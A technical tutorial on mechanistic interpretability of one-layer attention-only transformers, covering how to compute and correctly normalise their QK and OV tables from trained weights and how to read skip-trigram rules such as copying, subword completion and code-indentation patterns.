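# Reading skip-trigram tables from the heads of one-layer attention-only transformers

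## What a one-layer attention-only model computes

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. Given some text, it scores every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Large transformers have many layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of artificial neurons that process each position separately. A one-layer attention-only transformer has a single layer and no MLPs. It is a weak language model, but researchers study it because its whole computation fits into one short equation, and the matrices in that equation are tables whose rows and columns correspond to words.

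*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gives the standard account of the equation and the tables. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it on 22 December 2021. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models, a project called mechanistic interpretability. The work is similar to a programmer working back from a compiled program to readable source code. They began with models of zero, one and two layers because they thought patterns found there might help with larger ones.

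### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and stretches of white space. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or put out, about 50,000 in the Anthropic models. The equations represent each token as a "one-hot" vector t, a column of 50,000 numbers that are all zero except for a one in that token's place. The tables are readable because multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix.

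The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by a token's one-hot vector t gives the token's embedding, x = W_E t, a vector of length d_model, which is 768 in the typical Anthropic model. The residual stream at each position in the text starts as this embedding, and every later component adds to it.

At each position, an attention head adds to the residual stream a mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. Here, i is the position where the model is predicting the next token, and j is any position up to and including i. Each head uses its own four matrices as follows.

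1. W_Q turns the vector at position i into a short vector, the query. W_K turns the vector at each position j into another short vector, the key. Both have length d_head, typically 64.
2. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that pair of positions.
3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights A_ij. Positions after i get a weight of zero, so a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but never to later ones.
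4. W_V turns the vector at each position j into a value, again of length 64. The head averages the values, using the attention weights, and W_O turns the average back into a vector of length 768, which the head adds to the residual stream at position i.

After the heads, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector at position i into 50,000 logits. W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so each logit is the raw score for one candidate next token. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

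Leaving out the MLPs is a drastic step, because they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work. The omission is partly practical and partly mathematical, since an MLP applies a nonlinear function between two matrices, which prevents one from multiplying them into a single matrix. The equations also omit biases, layer normalisation and token positions, all of which need some handling in a real model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, divide every attention score by the square root of d_head, as most implementations do. The equations here omit that constant too, but one can fold it into W_Q.

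### Multiplying the model out

The derivation takes three steps, and none of them changes what the model computes.

The first concerns the heads. In the original transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues stacked the averaged values from all the heads into one long vector and multiplied it by one large output matrix. If we split that matrix into blocks, one for each head, the product becomes a sum in which each head's vector is multiplied only by its own block. The stacked version runs faster, but the sum shows that the heads work independently and in parallel, and that their contributions add.

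The second step merges the four matrices of a head into two. W_V and W_O act on the vector at each position, while the attention weights mix across positions, so the order of these operations makes no difference:

output_i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product W_O W_V gets the name W_OV. McCormick (2025) finds it clearer to apply the attention weights last, as on the right-hand side, although working code applies them before the output matrix. The same kind of regrouping removes the query and the key:

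score_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

We write W_Q^T W_K as W_QK. Two matrices now describe the head, without separate queries, keys or values. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it adds as a result. Both are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each maps its input through a vector of length 64. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes for W_OV.

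In the third step one puts the whole model on a line. The logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U (x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h x_j)

where h runs over the heads. Replace each x by W_E t and multiply out the bracket:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The attention weights A^h_ij are the softmax over positions j of the scores t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h W_E) t_j. Elhage and colleagues use the term path expansion for rewriting the model from a product with one factor for each layer into a sum with one term for each path from the input tokens to the logits. A model with twelve heads has thirteen such terms.

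The first term, W_U W_E, is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can contribute at most something like bigram statistics (how often one token directly follows another). It tends to represent pairs that no broader grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### The two tables

Each of the other terms contains two matrices whose rows and columns both correspond to vocabulary tokens. The query-key (QK) table is W_E^T W_QK W_E, and the output-value (OV) table is W_U W_OV W_E.

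| | QK table | OV table |
|---|---|---|
| A row belongs to | a current token | an out token (a candidate next token) |
| A column belongs to | a source token | a source token |
| An entry is | the attention score, before the softmax, from the current token to the source token | the change in the out token's logit when the source token receives all of the head's attention |

Each row of the QK table lists the head's scores for one current token, with one score for every source token that might appear earlier in the text. The softmax works along this row, over the tokens that actually appear there, so only the differences between scores in a row matter. Each column lists the scores that one source token gets from every possible current token. These scores belong to different rows, and Elhage and colleagues warn that they are not comparable across current tokens, so a higher score in a column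 need not mean more attention.

Each column of the OV table belongs to one source token and lists 50,000 logit changes, one for each possible next token. If the source token gets an attention weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.3 times that column to the logits. Each row shows which source tokens raise the logit of a particular out token and which lower it. The current token influences the head's output only through the attention weights, so if two different current tokens attend equally to the same source token, that source token changes the logits by the same amounts in both cases.

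The size of the tables depends only on the vocabulary. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used the same two definitions on a model with an eight-token vocabulary, where each table has 64 entries, compared with 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. Conventions vary between papers. Ferrando and colleagues write their vectors as rows, so their OV table is the transpose of the one here, and its rows correspond to source tokens.

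The tutorial *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* illustrates the different roles of the two tables with one-layer, one-head toy models trained to output the largest number in a short list of integers between 0 and 63. In the QK table, with the positional vectors included, larger source numbers had higher scores whatever the current number was. In the OV table, every number raised its own logit most. So the head attends to the largest number in the list and then promotes that number. One can work this out from plots of the two tables, without running the model on any lists.

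For ordinary text, the natural unit is smaller. It is the skip-trigram, "source … current → out", which combines one entry from the QK table with one from the OV table, both in the source token's column. For example, take the columns for the source token "keep". If the QK entry in the row for "in" is high for its row, and the OV entry in the row for "mind" is large, the head implements the skip-trigram "keep … in → mind". When the current token is "in" and "keep" occurred somewhere before it, the head attends to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Any number of other tokens may stand between the source and the current token.

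### Holding the attention weights fixed

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two tables separately, even though the running model always uses them together. They imagine running the model twice on the same text. On the first run, they record every head's attention weights, which in a one-layer model depend only on the text and the QK tables. On the second run, they use the recorded weights in place of the ones the heads would compute.

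In the second run each A^h_ij is a constant, so the logits are a weighted sum of columns from the direct path and the OV tables, which makes them a linear function of the tokens. Swapping the token at an earlier position j for another changes each head's contribution by A^h_ij times the difference between the new token's OV column and the old one's. That difference does not depend on the rest of the text.

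Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives an example small enough to do in one's head. Wong studied how many facts a single attention layer can store, using prompts of two tokens such as "Astrid born_in", to which the right continuation is "Singapore". For illustration he wrote out the tables of one head by hand. Every score in the QK table is 1, so the two tokens of a prompt always get half the attention each. The columns of the OV table, reduced to the two countries that matter, are these:

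| Source token | Change to "Malaysia" | Change to "Singapore" |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born_in", the head adds half of 4 to "Malaysia" and half of 2 to "Singapore". The totals are 2 and 1, so the model correctly predicts Malaysia. For "Bernard born_in", with the weights still at one half, the totals are 0 and 3, so it correctly predicts Singapore. "Astrid born_in" gives 0 and 1, and "Astrid lives_in" gives 1 and 0, so the model places her birth in Singapore and her home in Malaysia. The head gets all six facts about birth and residence right by adding up columns. Astrid's column is empty, so her two facts come entirely from the current token attending to itself, a case that is easy to forget because of the phrase "earlier token".

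Wong similarly describes the direct path and the OV table as linear operations on the tokens, and the QK table as more like a look-up table for filling in the attention weights. All the nonlinearity is in computing those weights. Because the softmax divides by a total, each weight depends on every token the head could have attended to. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and critics later pressed the point.

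The thought experiment has since become a working method. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze the attention patterns of much larger models so that they could trace linear effects between parts of the model, and called this a standard approach. It separates what a model does given its attention patterns from why it attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question, starting from the fact that attention scores before the softmax are bilinear, which means that the score is linear in each position when the other is held fixed. In a one-layer model, the QK table is this bilinear function written out for every pair of tokens.

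### The original claim

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues concluded from the expanded equation that one can understand a one-layer attention-only transformer as "an ensemble of a bigram model and several 'skip-trigram' models". The bigram model is the direct path, each head supplies one skip-trigram model, and the ensemble adds their logits. They also claimed that one can get the bigram and skip-trigram tables directly from the weights, without running the model. A model with twelve heads has twenty-five tables, one for the direct path and two for each head.

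A skip-trigram is written "A… BC", where A is the source token, B the current token and C the out token. The name adapts "skip-gram", from a paper by Mikolov and colleagues on word embeddings. A trigram is a run of three tokens; in a skip-trigram, any number of tokens may separate A from B, but C directly follows B.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later explained the wording in a comment on the essay *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. He wrote that he and his colleagues had introduced skip-trigrams as a way to think about pairs of entries in the QK and OV matrices. He meant the word "independent" in the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" to describe the models, one for each head, and not the rules inside a head.

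## Computing the two tables from trained weights

Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained have 12 heads of dimension 64. In all of them, the width d_model equals the number of heads times the head dimension, so most have a width of 768. One larger example has 32 heads of dimension 128, which gives a width of 4,096. The models have a context length of 2,048 tokens.

Anyone who wants to repeat the work can download a similar model. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, later trained twelve small models and put them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The relevant one is *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code*. Its page has no description, but going by its name, it is an attention-only model with one layer and a width of 512, trained on C4 (a large collection of web pages) and computer code. The weights file, *model_final.pth*, is 205 MB, or about 51 million numbers at four bytes each.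 The four attention matrices account for only one million of these (4 × 512 × 512). Nearly all the rest must be in W_E and W_U, which puts the vocabulary at just under 50,000 tokens, much as in the Anthropic models.

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for inspecting the internals of language models, can open the file with its older loader, HookedTransformer. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks that loader as deprecated since version 3.0, but it will keep working throughout the 3.x versions.

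### Preparing the weights

The expanded equation leaves out layer normalisation, biases and the scaling of the attention scores. A trained model usually has all of these, so the tables will not match its behaviour unless the calculation includes them.

Layer normalisation acts on each vector that a component reads from the residual stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The TransformerLens notes *further comments* explain that every step except the division is ordinary linear algebra that can be merged into the next weight matrix. The division can't be merged because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, which leaves the result unchanged, whereas multiplying by a matrix would double the result.

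The heads of a one-layer model take only token embeddings as input, and there are only about 50,000 of those, so Elhage and colleagues applied layer normalisation to every column of W_E in advance and then ignored it. The normalised matrix replaces W_E in the QK and OV tables. The direct path keeps the original W_E, because the residual stream carries the unnormalised embedding through to the end. The method is exact only if the model adds no position information to the residual stream. If a model adds a position vector to the embedding first, it normalises the sum, so the standard deviation depends on position as well as on the token.

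A second layer normalisation comes just before W_U, and this one cannot be removed entirely. Its learned weights merge into W_U, but it also divides by the standard deviation of the final vector at position i, which contains the output of every head and so depends on the whole text. Every contribution at that position is divided by the same number, so the ranking of out tokens within an OV column and the ratios between entries stay the same. Reading an entry as an actual change in a logit requires a typical value of the divisor, which one can get by running the model on ordinary text.

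Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, avoided the problem by training a one-layer model without any normalisation or biases, so that each path is a fixed product of matrices. (Their model does have an MLP, but its heads have the same two tables.)

Biases are easier. Suppose a head adds a bias b_Q to its queries and b_K to its keys. Then

score_ij = (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + (terms without j)

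The terms without j change every score from position i by the same amount, so the softmax cancels them. Both terms containing b_K are of this kind, so the key bias has no effect. The query bias raises or lowers each source token's score by an amount that is the same for every current token. Adding b_Q to each query before multiplying by the keys accounts for this.

The value bias b_V drops out of the tables for another reason. Attention weights sum to one, so the head adds W_O b_V to the residual stream wherever it attends. Summing these vectors over all heads and multiplying by W_U gives a fixed adjustment to the logits that does not depend on the source tokens.

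The last correction, dividing by √d_head, is the easiest to forget. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the library's attention code, shows that the running model divides each score by √d_head by default, whereas the QK property returns the plain product of the query and key weights. With a head dimension of 64, scores computed from that property are eight times too large. A true difference of 1 between two scores means that one source token gets 2.7 times as much attention as the other, but the uncorrected difference of 8 would mean almost 3,000 times as much. The library also writes vectors as rows, so its matrices are the transposes of the ones here.

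Two people could also get different numbers from the same model because they used different versions of the library. By default, HookedTransformer merges the layer-norm weights into the neighbouring matrices and centres some of the others by subtracting averages that cannot affect the predictions. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced that the new loader leaves the raw weights alone unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode(). The merging covers only the learned weights and biases of the normalisation, so the user still has to centre and rescale the columns of W_E.

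### Position and positional heads

Elhage and colleagues' models add a position vector to what the head reads just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K, and at no other point. The values never contain it, so the OV table needs no correction. The attention score does. Write e_i for the normalised embedding of the token at position i, and p_i for the position vector. The score is then

score_ij = (e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j)

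and multiplying out gives a sum of four terms:

| Term | What it allows the head to favour |
|---|---|
| e_i^T W_QK e_j | certain source tokens, given the current token (this is the QK table) |
| e_i^T W_QK p_j | certain positions, given the current token |
| p_i^T W_QK e_j | certain source tokens, given how far into the text the current token is |
| p_i^T W_QK p_j | certain positions or distances, whatever the tokens are |

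Vectors for absolute positions can express a distance. The position vectors in these models consist of pairs of entries, sin ωi and cos ωi, with a different frequency ω for each pair. The dot product of a pair at position i with the same pair at position j is cos ω(i − j), which depends only on the distance. If W_QK also rotates each pair through its angle ω, the result becomes cos ω(i − j − 1), which is largest when j is the position just before i. Summing these terms over many frequencies gives a sharp peak at that position, so the head attends to the previous token.

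Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tended to have a few heads of this sort, including one that attends either to the current token or to the one before it. The QK table of such a head has 2.5 billion entries like any other, and a search will always find a largest one, but the entries hardly influence where the head attends. Suppose the position terms give the previous token an advantage of 8 over every other position, while the token scores in a row differ by at most 2. The position advantage multiplies the previous token's attention relative to any other token's by about 3,000, while the token scores can change that ratio by a factor of at most about 7. The OV table is still worth reading. When the head attends to the previous token, the table describes how that token affects the prediction of the token two places after it, so the "skip-trigrams" are ordinary trigrams.

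To find the positional heads, one can therefore compare how much each of the four terms varies across source positions, since anything constant along a row cancels. A more direct test is to delete the position terms and see whether the model gets worse. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did both in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, a task on which position should be irrelevant. Before splitting the scores, they moved the average of the position vectors into the token embeddings, so that the position part contained only departures from the average. The token part of the score rose by about 1.24 for each step up in the source number, while entries in the position part had an average size of only 0.31. Setting the position part to zero barely changed the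 average accuracy, from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The averaging is also worth doing for text models, though only the average current position affects the result. The average source position adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it cancels in the softmax. The average current position adds an amount that depends on the source token, through the term p_i^T W_QK e_j, so a token table that omits it will be slightly wrong everywhere.

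Heads in language models are seldom as clear-cut as those of Gross and colleagues. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a head in a multi-layer model that shows previous-token behaviour but puts only around 60% of its attention on the previous position. Something else has to account for the other 40%, and the token table is one place to look. It is sensible to report the share of the variation that comes from position next to each head's table, instead of sorting the heads into two bins.

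Other ways of encoding position need other adjustments. Turner and colleagues' model adds position vectors to the residual stream, so position affects the values too. They treated positions as extra vocabulary. With 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, a head's QK table is 5,120 by 5,120 and contains all four kinds of term. Its OV table has a column for each position as well as for each token. GPT-2 also adds position to the residual stream, which complicates reading its first layer. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position before taking the dot product. The token score then changes with distance, so a head has a separate QK table for every distance between the source and the current token.

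### Tables too large to write out

At four bytes per number, one table for a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up 10 GB. A model with twelve heads has 24 of these tables, plus the direct path. Turner and colleagues could write out their tables in full only because their vocabulary is so small. Even so, their model grew from 2.9 million parameters to 331 million explicit weights, including those that involve the MLP.

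Fortunately nobody needs the whole table at once. Like W_QK and W_OV, it has a rank of at most 64. Elhage and colleagues advise splitting a chain of matrix products at its narrowest point and storing the two halves:

QK table = (W_Q W_E)^T (W_K W_E)

OV table = (W_U W_O) (W_V W_E)

Each bracket is a matrix with 64 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The two brackets for a table hold 6.4 million numbers, or 26 MB, and determine all 2.5 billion of its entries exactly. For the QK table, the brackets are the queries and keys of every token. To get the row for the current token "in", one multiplies its query by all the keys, which takes 3.2 million multiplications and is almost instantaneous on a laptop. An OV column works the same way, starting from the value of one source token. To search an entire table, one can compute a thousand rows at a time and keep only the largest entries from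 each batch.

Summary statistics can also be computed efficiently. For example, the eigenvalues of an OV table are useful as a measure of copying, and they can be found from a much smaller matrix. If A is the left-hand factor of the table and B the right-hand one, the table AB is 50,000 by 50,000, while BA is only 64 by 64. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If ABv = λv with λ not zero, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, with eigenvector Bv. All the other eigenvalues of AB are zero.

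The identity does not carry over to the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that a bug in their software had swapped the order of the factors when computing this norm. For example, let A be the column (1, 0)^T and B the row (0, 1). Then AB is a two-by-two matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner, so its norm is 1, while BA is the number 0, so its norm is 0, even though all the eigenvalues of both are zero. Chris Olah, who wrote the published correction, suggests that whoever wrote the code may have applied reasoning about eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

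The bug affected one diagram, which shows how strongly heads in a two-layer model use the output of heads in the layer below. The corrected version shows more of this interaction. The one-layer tables were unaffected. The correct shortcut computes the square of the norm as the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T), a product of two 64-by-64 matrices.

The tables are worth testing before they are interpreted. The test is to compute the attention weights and logits for a short text from the stored factors and the position terms, apply the final layer normalisation, and compare the result with the logits of the running model. In a one-layer attention-only model, the two should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the usual causes are a missing √d_head, an omitted query bias or a transposed matrix.

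### Which entries one can compare

Two correct tables for the same model can look different, because some changes to the entries don't affect the predictions. Adding a constant c to every score in one row of the QK table leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax turns each score s into e^(s + c) = e^c e^s, and the factor e^c cancels between the numerator and denominator. Such a constant has no direct effect on the training loss, so each current token's row can end up with a different one. The keys usually add one. Any part they all share, whether from the key bias or the token embeddings, adds the same amount to every score in a row, and that amount differs from row to row.

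In the OV table, adding a constant to a column does not change the output probabilities. If a source token has attention weight A, adding c to all 50,000 entries in its column raises every logit by A × c, and the final softmax cancels the shift. The uncontroversial fix is to subtract the column's mean. The easiest way is to subtract the average row of W_U from each of its rows, which centres every OV column at once. Each entry then gives the change in an out token's logit relative to the average change across out tokens.

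The QK table is harder, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clear right answer, although their way of presenting skip-trigrams depends on having one. They pick a source token and list the current tokens with the largest scores for it, which means reading down a column. A current token can get onto this list merely because the scores across its whole row are high.

One option is to centre the rows too, by subtracting the average key from all the keys. This takes little compute and needs no text. Each entry then measures a source token's advantage over the average token in the vocabulary. But the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that almost never occur, and a plain average weights each of them as heavily as "the". Weighting the tokens by frequency reduces this problem.

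Comparing a score with the average of the others has a deeper problem, because the softmax compares e^s with the sum of the other scores' exponentials, and one high score can dominate that sum. The alternative is to fix a reference context, such as a few hundred tokens of ordinary text, and rank each source token by the attention weight it would get if it appeared there.

The two methods can give very different results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a source token has a score of 3 in the rows of two current tokens, and the reference context contains ten other tokens. In the first row, all ten have a score of 0. In the second, one has a score of 6 and the other nine have −2/3, so the average is again 0. Centring on the reference tokens gives the source token 3 in both rows, but its attention weight is 0.67 in the first row and 0.05 in the second.

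Both methods in effect subtract one number from each row. Centring subtracts the mean score, and the reference context subtracts the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. Neither changes the order of source tokens within a row, so the choice matters only for comparisons between current tokens. The reference context is better for these comparisons because the head also normalises its scores with a softmax when it runs.

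Its weakness is that the answer depends on the context, and a longer context gives smaller weights. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module* notes that heads often use the first position as a "resting position", so the library by default puts a special token at the start of every text. If heads in the model being studied use the first position this way, a reference context without such a token will overstate every other weight. A published ranking of this kind should include its reference context.

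### From two entries to a change in odds

Suppose that a text consists of three tokens, "Paris", "the" and "in", and that "in" is the current token. In the row for "in", after division by √d_head, a head's QK table has the score 3 for "Paris", 0 for "the" and 0 for "in" itself. Position plays no part. The attention weight of "Paris" is

e^3 / (e^3 + e^0 + e^0) = 20.1 / 22.1 = 0.91

and the other two tokens get 0.045 each. Had all three scores been higher by 10, the weights would be the same. Had one forgotten the √d_head, the score for "Paris" would have appeared as 24, and the head would have seemed to ignore the other tokens altogether.

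Suppose the OV column for "Paris" has +4 for the out token "Paris", +2 for "France", and zeros elsewhere, and the columns for "the" and "in" are all zeros. The head then adds 0.91 × 4 ≈ 3.6 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.91 × 2 ≈ 1.8 to that of "France".

Odds are exponentials of logit differences, so adding 3.6 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any token whose logit the head does not change by e^3.6, or about 38 using unrounded figures. For "France" the factor is about 6. The resulting probabilities depend on the rest of the model. If "Paris" and "France" would each have had a probability of 1% without this head, they now have about 27% and 4%. The final layer normalisation can change these figures substantially. With a divisor of 2 instead of 1, the two factors fall to about 6 and 2.5.

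It is also possible to express the QK score in logits. Turner and colleagues derive what happens to the weights when a single score changes. If a source token has attention weight A and its score falls by δ, the weights of all the other tokens grow by a factor of 1/r, where

r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−δ))

Lowering the score of "Paris" from 3 to 0 gives r = 0.136, and the attention weights of "the" and "in" each rise from 0.045 to one third because all three scores are now equal. In this text, the head then adds only 1.3 to the logit of "Paris", which is 2.3 less than with a score of 3.

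This result depends on the other tokens in the text. If a hundred tokens with a score of 0 replaced "the" and "in", the weight of "Paris" would be 0.17 and its odds would less than double. In a full context of 2,048 tokens, with every other score still at 0, the weight would be about 0.01 and the odds would rise by 4%. To have much influence over such a distance, a head needs scores well above 3, or most of the other tokens must score well below 0.

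## Reading the largest entries and sorting the rules they show

Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest, taking one source token at a time. Their procedure has four steps, illustrated here with the source token "perfect". The example comes from their paper, and *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* spells it out.

1. Pick a head and a source token.
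2. Go down the source token's column in the QK table and note the current tokens with the highest scores. For "perfect", these are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides".
3. Go down its column in the OV table and note the out tokens with the largest entries. "Perfect" itself comes first, and "super", "absolute" and "pure" have smaller entries.
4. Pair every current token from step 2 with every out token from step 3.

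Four current tokens and four out tokens give sixteen skip-trigrams, among them "perfect … looks → perfect" and "perfect … is → pure". Each current token can be paired with each out token because the OV column is the same whichever current token attends to "perfect". All sixteen rules happen to make sense because any of these adjectives can follow any of these verbs. Other source tokens also produce some nonsensical rules, such as "keep … in → bay".

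Elhage and colleagues chose the source tokens in their paper by hand to show interesting behaviour, but the current and out tokens are the top entries in their columns, with an ellipsis wherever the researchers skipped one. The examples are therefore good evidence that particular rules exist and are strong, but they don't show how many of the other 50,000 or so source tokens have columns that make as much sense.

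For that, one has to go to the uncurated lists of largest entries that the researchers published alongside the paper. Schoeninger (2023), in notes for a reading group at the software company Oxen.ai, gives the formula that ranked the source tokens in the list for the 12-head model:

rank score = (largest entry in the QK column) × (largest entry in the OV column) × (frequency of the source token)^0.1

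The formula favours source tokens that at least one current token attends to strongly and that have a large effect on at least one out token. Frequency has little effect because its exponent is only 0.1. Being a million times rarer lowers a token's score by only a factor of four, so a rule can rank high even if it almost never applies.

The lists are less striking than the examples in the paper. Schoeninger noticed that one head's list was full of conjunctions such as "and" and "or", along with commas. Another had verbs and prepositions such as "be", "to" and "over", and a third had capital letters and numbers. He enjoyed guessing why each head attended where it did, but found it hard to say exactly what caused one token to influence another. This is only one reader's impression, but it suggests that readers who have seen only the hand-picked rows will expect the average head to be tidier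 than it is.

### Copying and near-copying

Most heads in the one-layer models use a very large part of their capacity for copying. The OV column of a source token raises the logit of that same token, and the QK table gives the source token high scores only from current tokens that it could plausibly follow. For example, "perfect" can directly follow "looks" or "provides", so the head attends to an earlier "perfect" from those words.

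Copying helps because texts repeat words. The direct path gives only a long, fixed list of words that tend to follow "is". If "perfect" has already appeared in the text, it is more likely to come next than the thousands of other adjectives that could. If no suitable word has appeared, the direct path's prediction doesn't change.

*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives two invented sentences in which blind copying goes wrong. In "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot ___", the rule "dog … hot → dog" promotes "dog", but the right word is "day". In the other, a man "computing the weather in his head" expects a lot of cloud, and the attention head promotes "computing" as the word after "cloud" when it should be "cover". A one-layer head attends to earlier words that could come next, but it reads only tokens, so it can't detect that the earlier "dog" followed "the"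 rather than "hot". A two-layer model can look for the whole pair "hot dog". A one-layer model may still avoid these mistakes, because the direct path and the other heads also affect the prediction.

The smaller entries for "super", "absolute" and "pure" show a looser kind of copying, in which the head promotes both the source token and words of the same type. A reviewer who has called one thing "perfect" may well call the next "super". These rules also protect the model against a poor guess about the exact word, because they raise the probability of related words that are also likely.

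Copying is just as useful in markup. In LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, a dollar sign opens a formula and `\lambda` prints λ. Elhage and colleagues found the rule "lambda … `$\` → lambda". An author who has used λ once will probably need it again, and the backslash shows that the name of a symbol or command comes next. The rule "nbsp … `>&` → nbsp" does the same for HTML. There, `&nbsp;` stands for a space where the browser must not break the line, and pages that contain one often contain dozens. The `>` in the rule closes the tag before the space.

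### Words in pieces

Some copying is hard to recognise because the source token and the out token look different. Tokenisers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Ralph" is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the tokeniser splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" because it has no single token for the bare name. A common word might have tokens for both forms, but less common words often do not.

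Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in this situation. When the current token is "R", such a head attends to earlier tokens that might be the complete word, such as " Ralph", and promotes "alph". Without the rule, the model would have to choose between all the names and words that begin with R. A copying score that measures only whether each token promotes itself would miss these rules, although a reader would say the model had copied a name.

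The researchers compare the rule to an induction head, which they found only in models with two or more layers. An induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. This normally takes two layers, because a head in the first layer has to pass on which token came before each position. Here the single token " Ralph" contains both the "R" and its continuation, so one layer is enough.

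"Israel … K → nes" looks similar but copies nothing, since neither "K" nor "nes" is part of "Israel". The tokeniser splits "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament, into pieces. Many tokens can follow a bare "K", but an earlier mention of Israel makes "nes" much more likely. The rule covers only this piece, and the model predicts the rest of the name separately, with "nes" as the current token.

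Anyone who has not heard of the Knesset will find this entry meaningless. It helps to join the current and out tokens first, which gives "Knes", and then treat the source token as a hint about the subject. If that fails, Elhage and colleagues recommend typing the skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions. These quickly show which words people write together, which is also what the model learned from. An entry may still be meaningful if the search fails, especially if it comes from computer code, because people seldom search for fragments of code.

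### Code, markup and set phrases

The remaining examples, which Schoeninger lists in his notes, link different words that belong to one construction:

| Source | Current | Out | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a new line with two tabs | a new line with one tab | else, elif, except | Python keywords that can follow the end of an indented block |
| open | the comma after a file name | rb, wb, r, w | the part of a Python command that says whether to read or write a file |
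| tbody | `<` | td | a cell inside the body of an HTML table |
| keep | in | mind | "keep this in mind" |
| back | and | forth | "back and forth" |
| past | and | present | "past and present" |

In each row, the current token alone is a poor predictor of the next one. Almost anything can follow "and", so the direct path can't raise the probability of "forth" much, and an opening `<` could begin any HTML tag. The source token narrows the choice. In "back and forth", the source token comes immediately before the current token, but an unrelated "back" three sentences earlier triggers the same rule, with a strength that depends on how much attention it receives among all the tokens in between.

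The rule about tabs is the cleverest. Python programmers indent the lines that belong to an "if" statement, and the block ends where the indentation does. If an earlier line had two tabs and the new one has only one, a block has probably just ended, and the line after a block often begins with "else", "elif" or "except". The rule is still crude, because it applies even if the line with two tabs wasn't the previous one or the block didn't begin with "if".

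The indentation rule also depends entirely on the tokeniser, which merges a line break and the tabs after it into one token. Each depth of indentation therefore has its own token, so one entry in the QK table can compare two depths. If every tab were its own token, the current token would be the same plain tab at any depth, and no skip-trigram could express the rule. The LaTeX example depends on the tokeniser keeping the backslash apart from the letters, so that the model always reaches a point where the current token ends in a backslash and the name of a symbol or command must follow. If `\lambda` were one token, this would be ordinary copying after a dollar sign.

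Two models trained on the same text with different tokenisers can therefore have very different lists of rules. Before interpreting a list, it helps to run a few lines of typical text through the tokeniser and to print tokens with spaces, tabs and line breaks visible. Otherwise " Ralph" and "Ralph" look identical, and the tab rule appears to link two blanks.

### Where the associations come from

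All these rules reflect regularities in the training text, but that does not explain why training stores them as a QK table that directs attention back from plausible places and an OV table that promotes families of words. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives both tables from the statistics of the text.

Their model has no MLPs and no embeddings. Each word enters as a one-hot vector, and the residual stream has one number per vocabulary word, so the attention, value and output matrices all have one row and one column per word. In effect, the researchers trained the tables directly. The model has three attention layers, each with a single attention pattern. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and kept only the 3,000 most frequent words. Each training sequence had 200 words.

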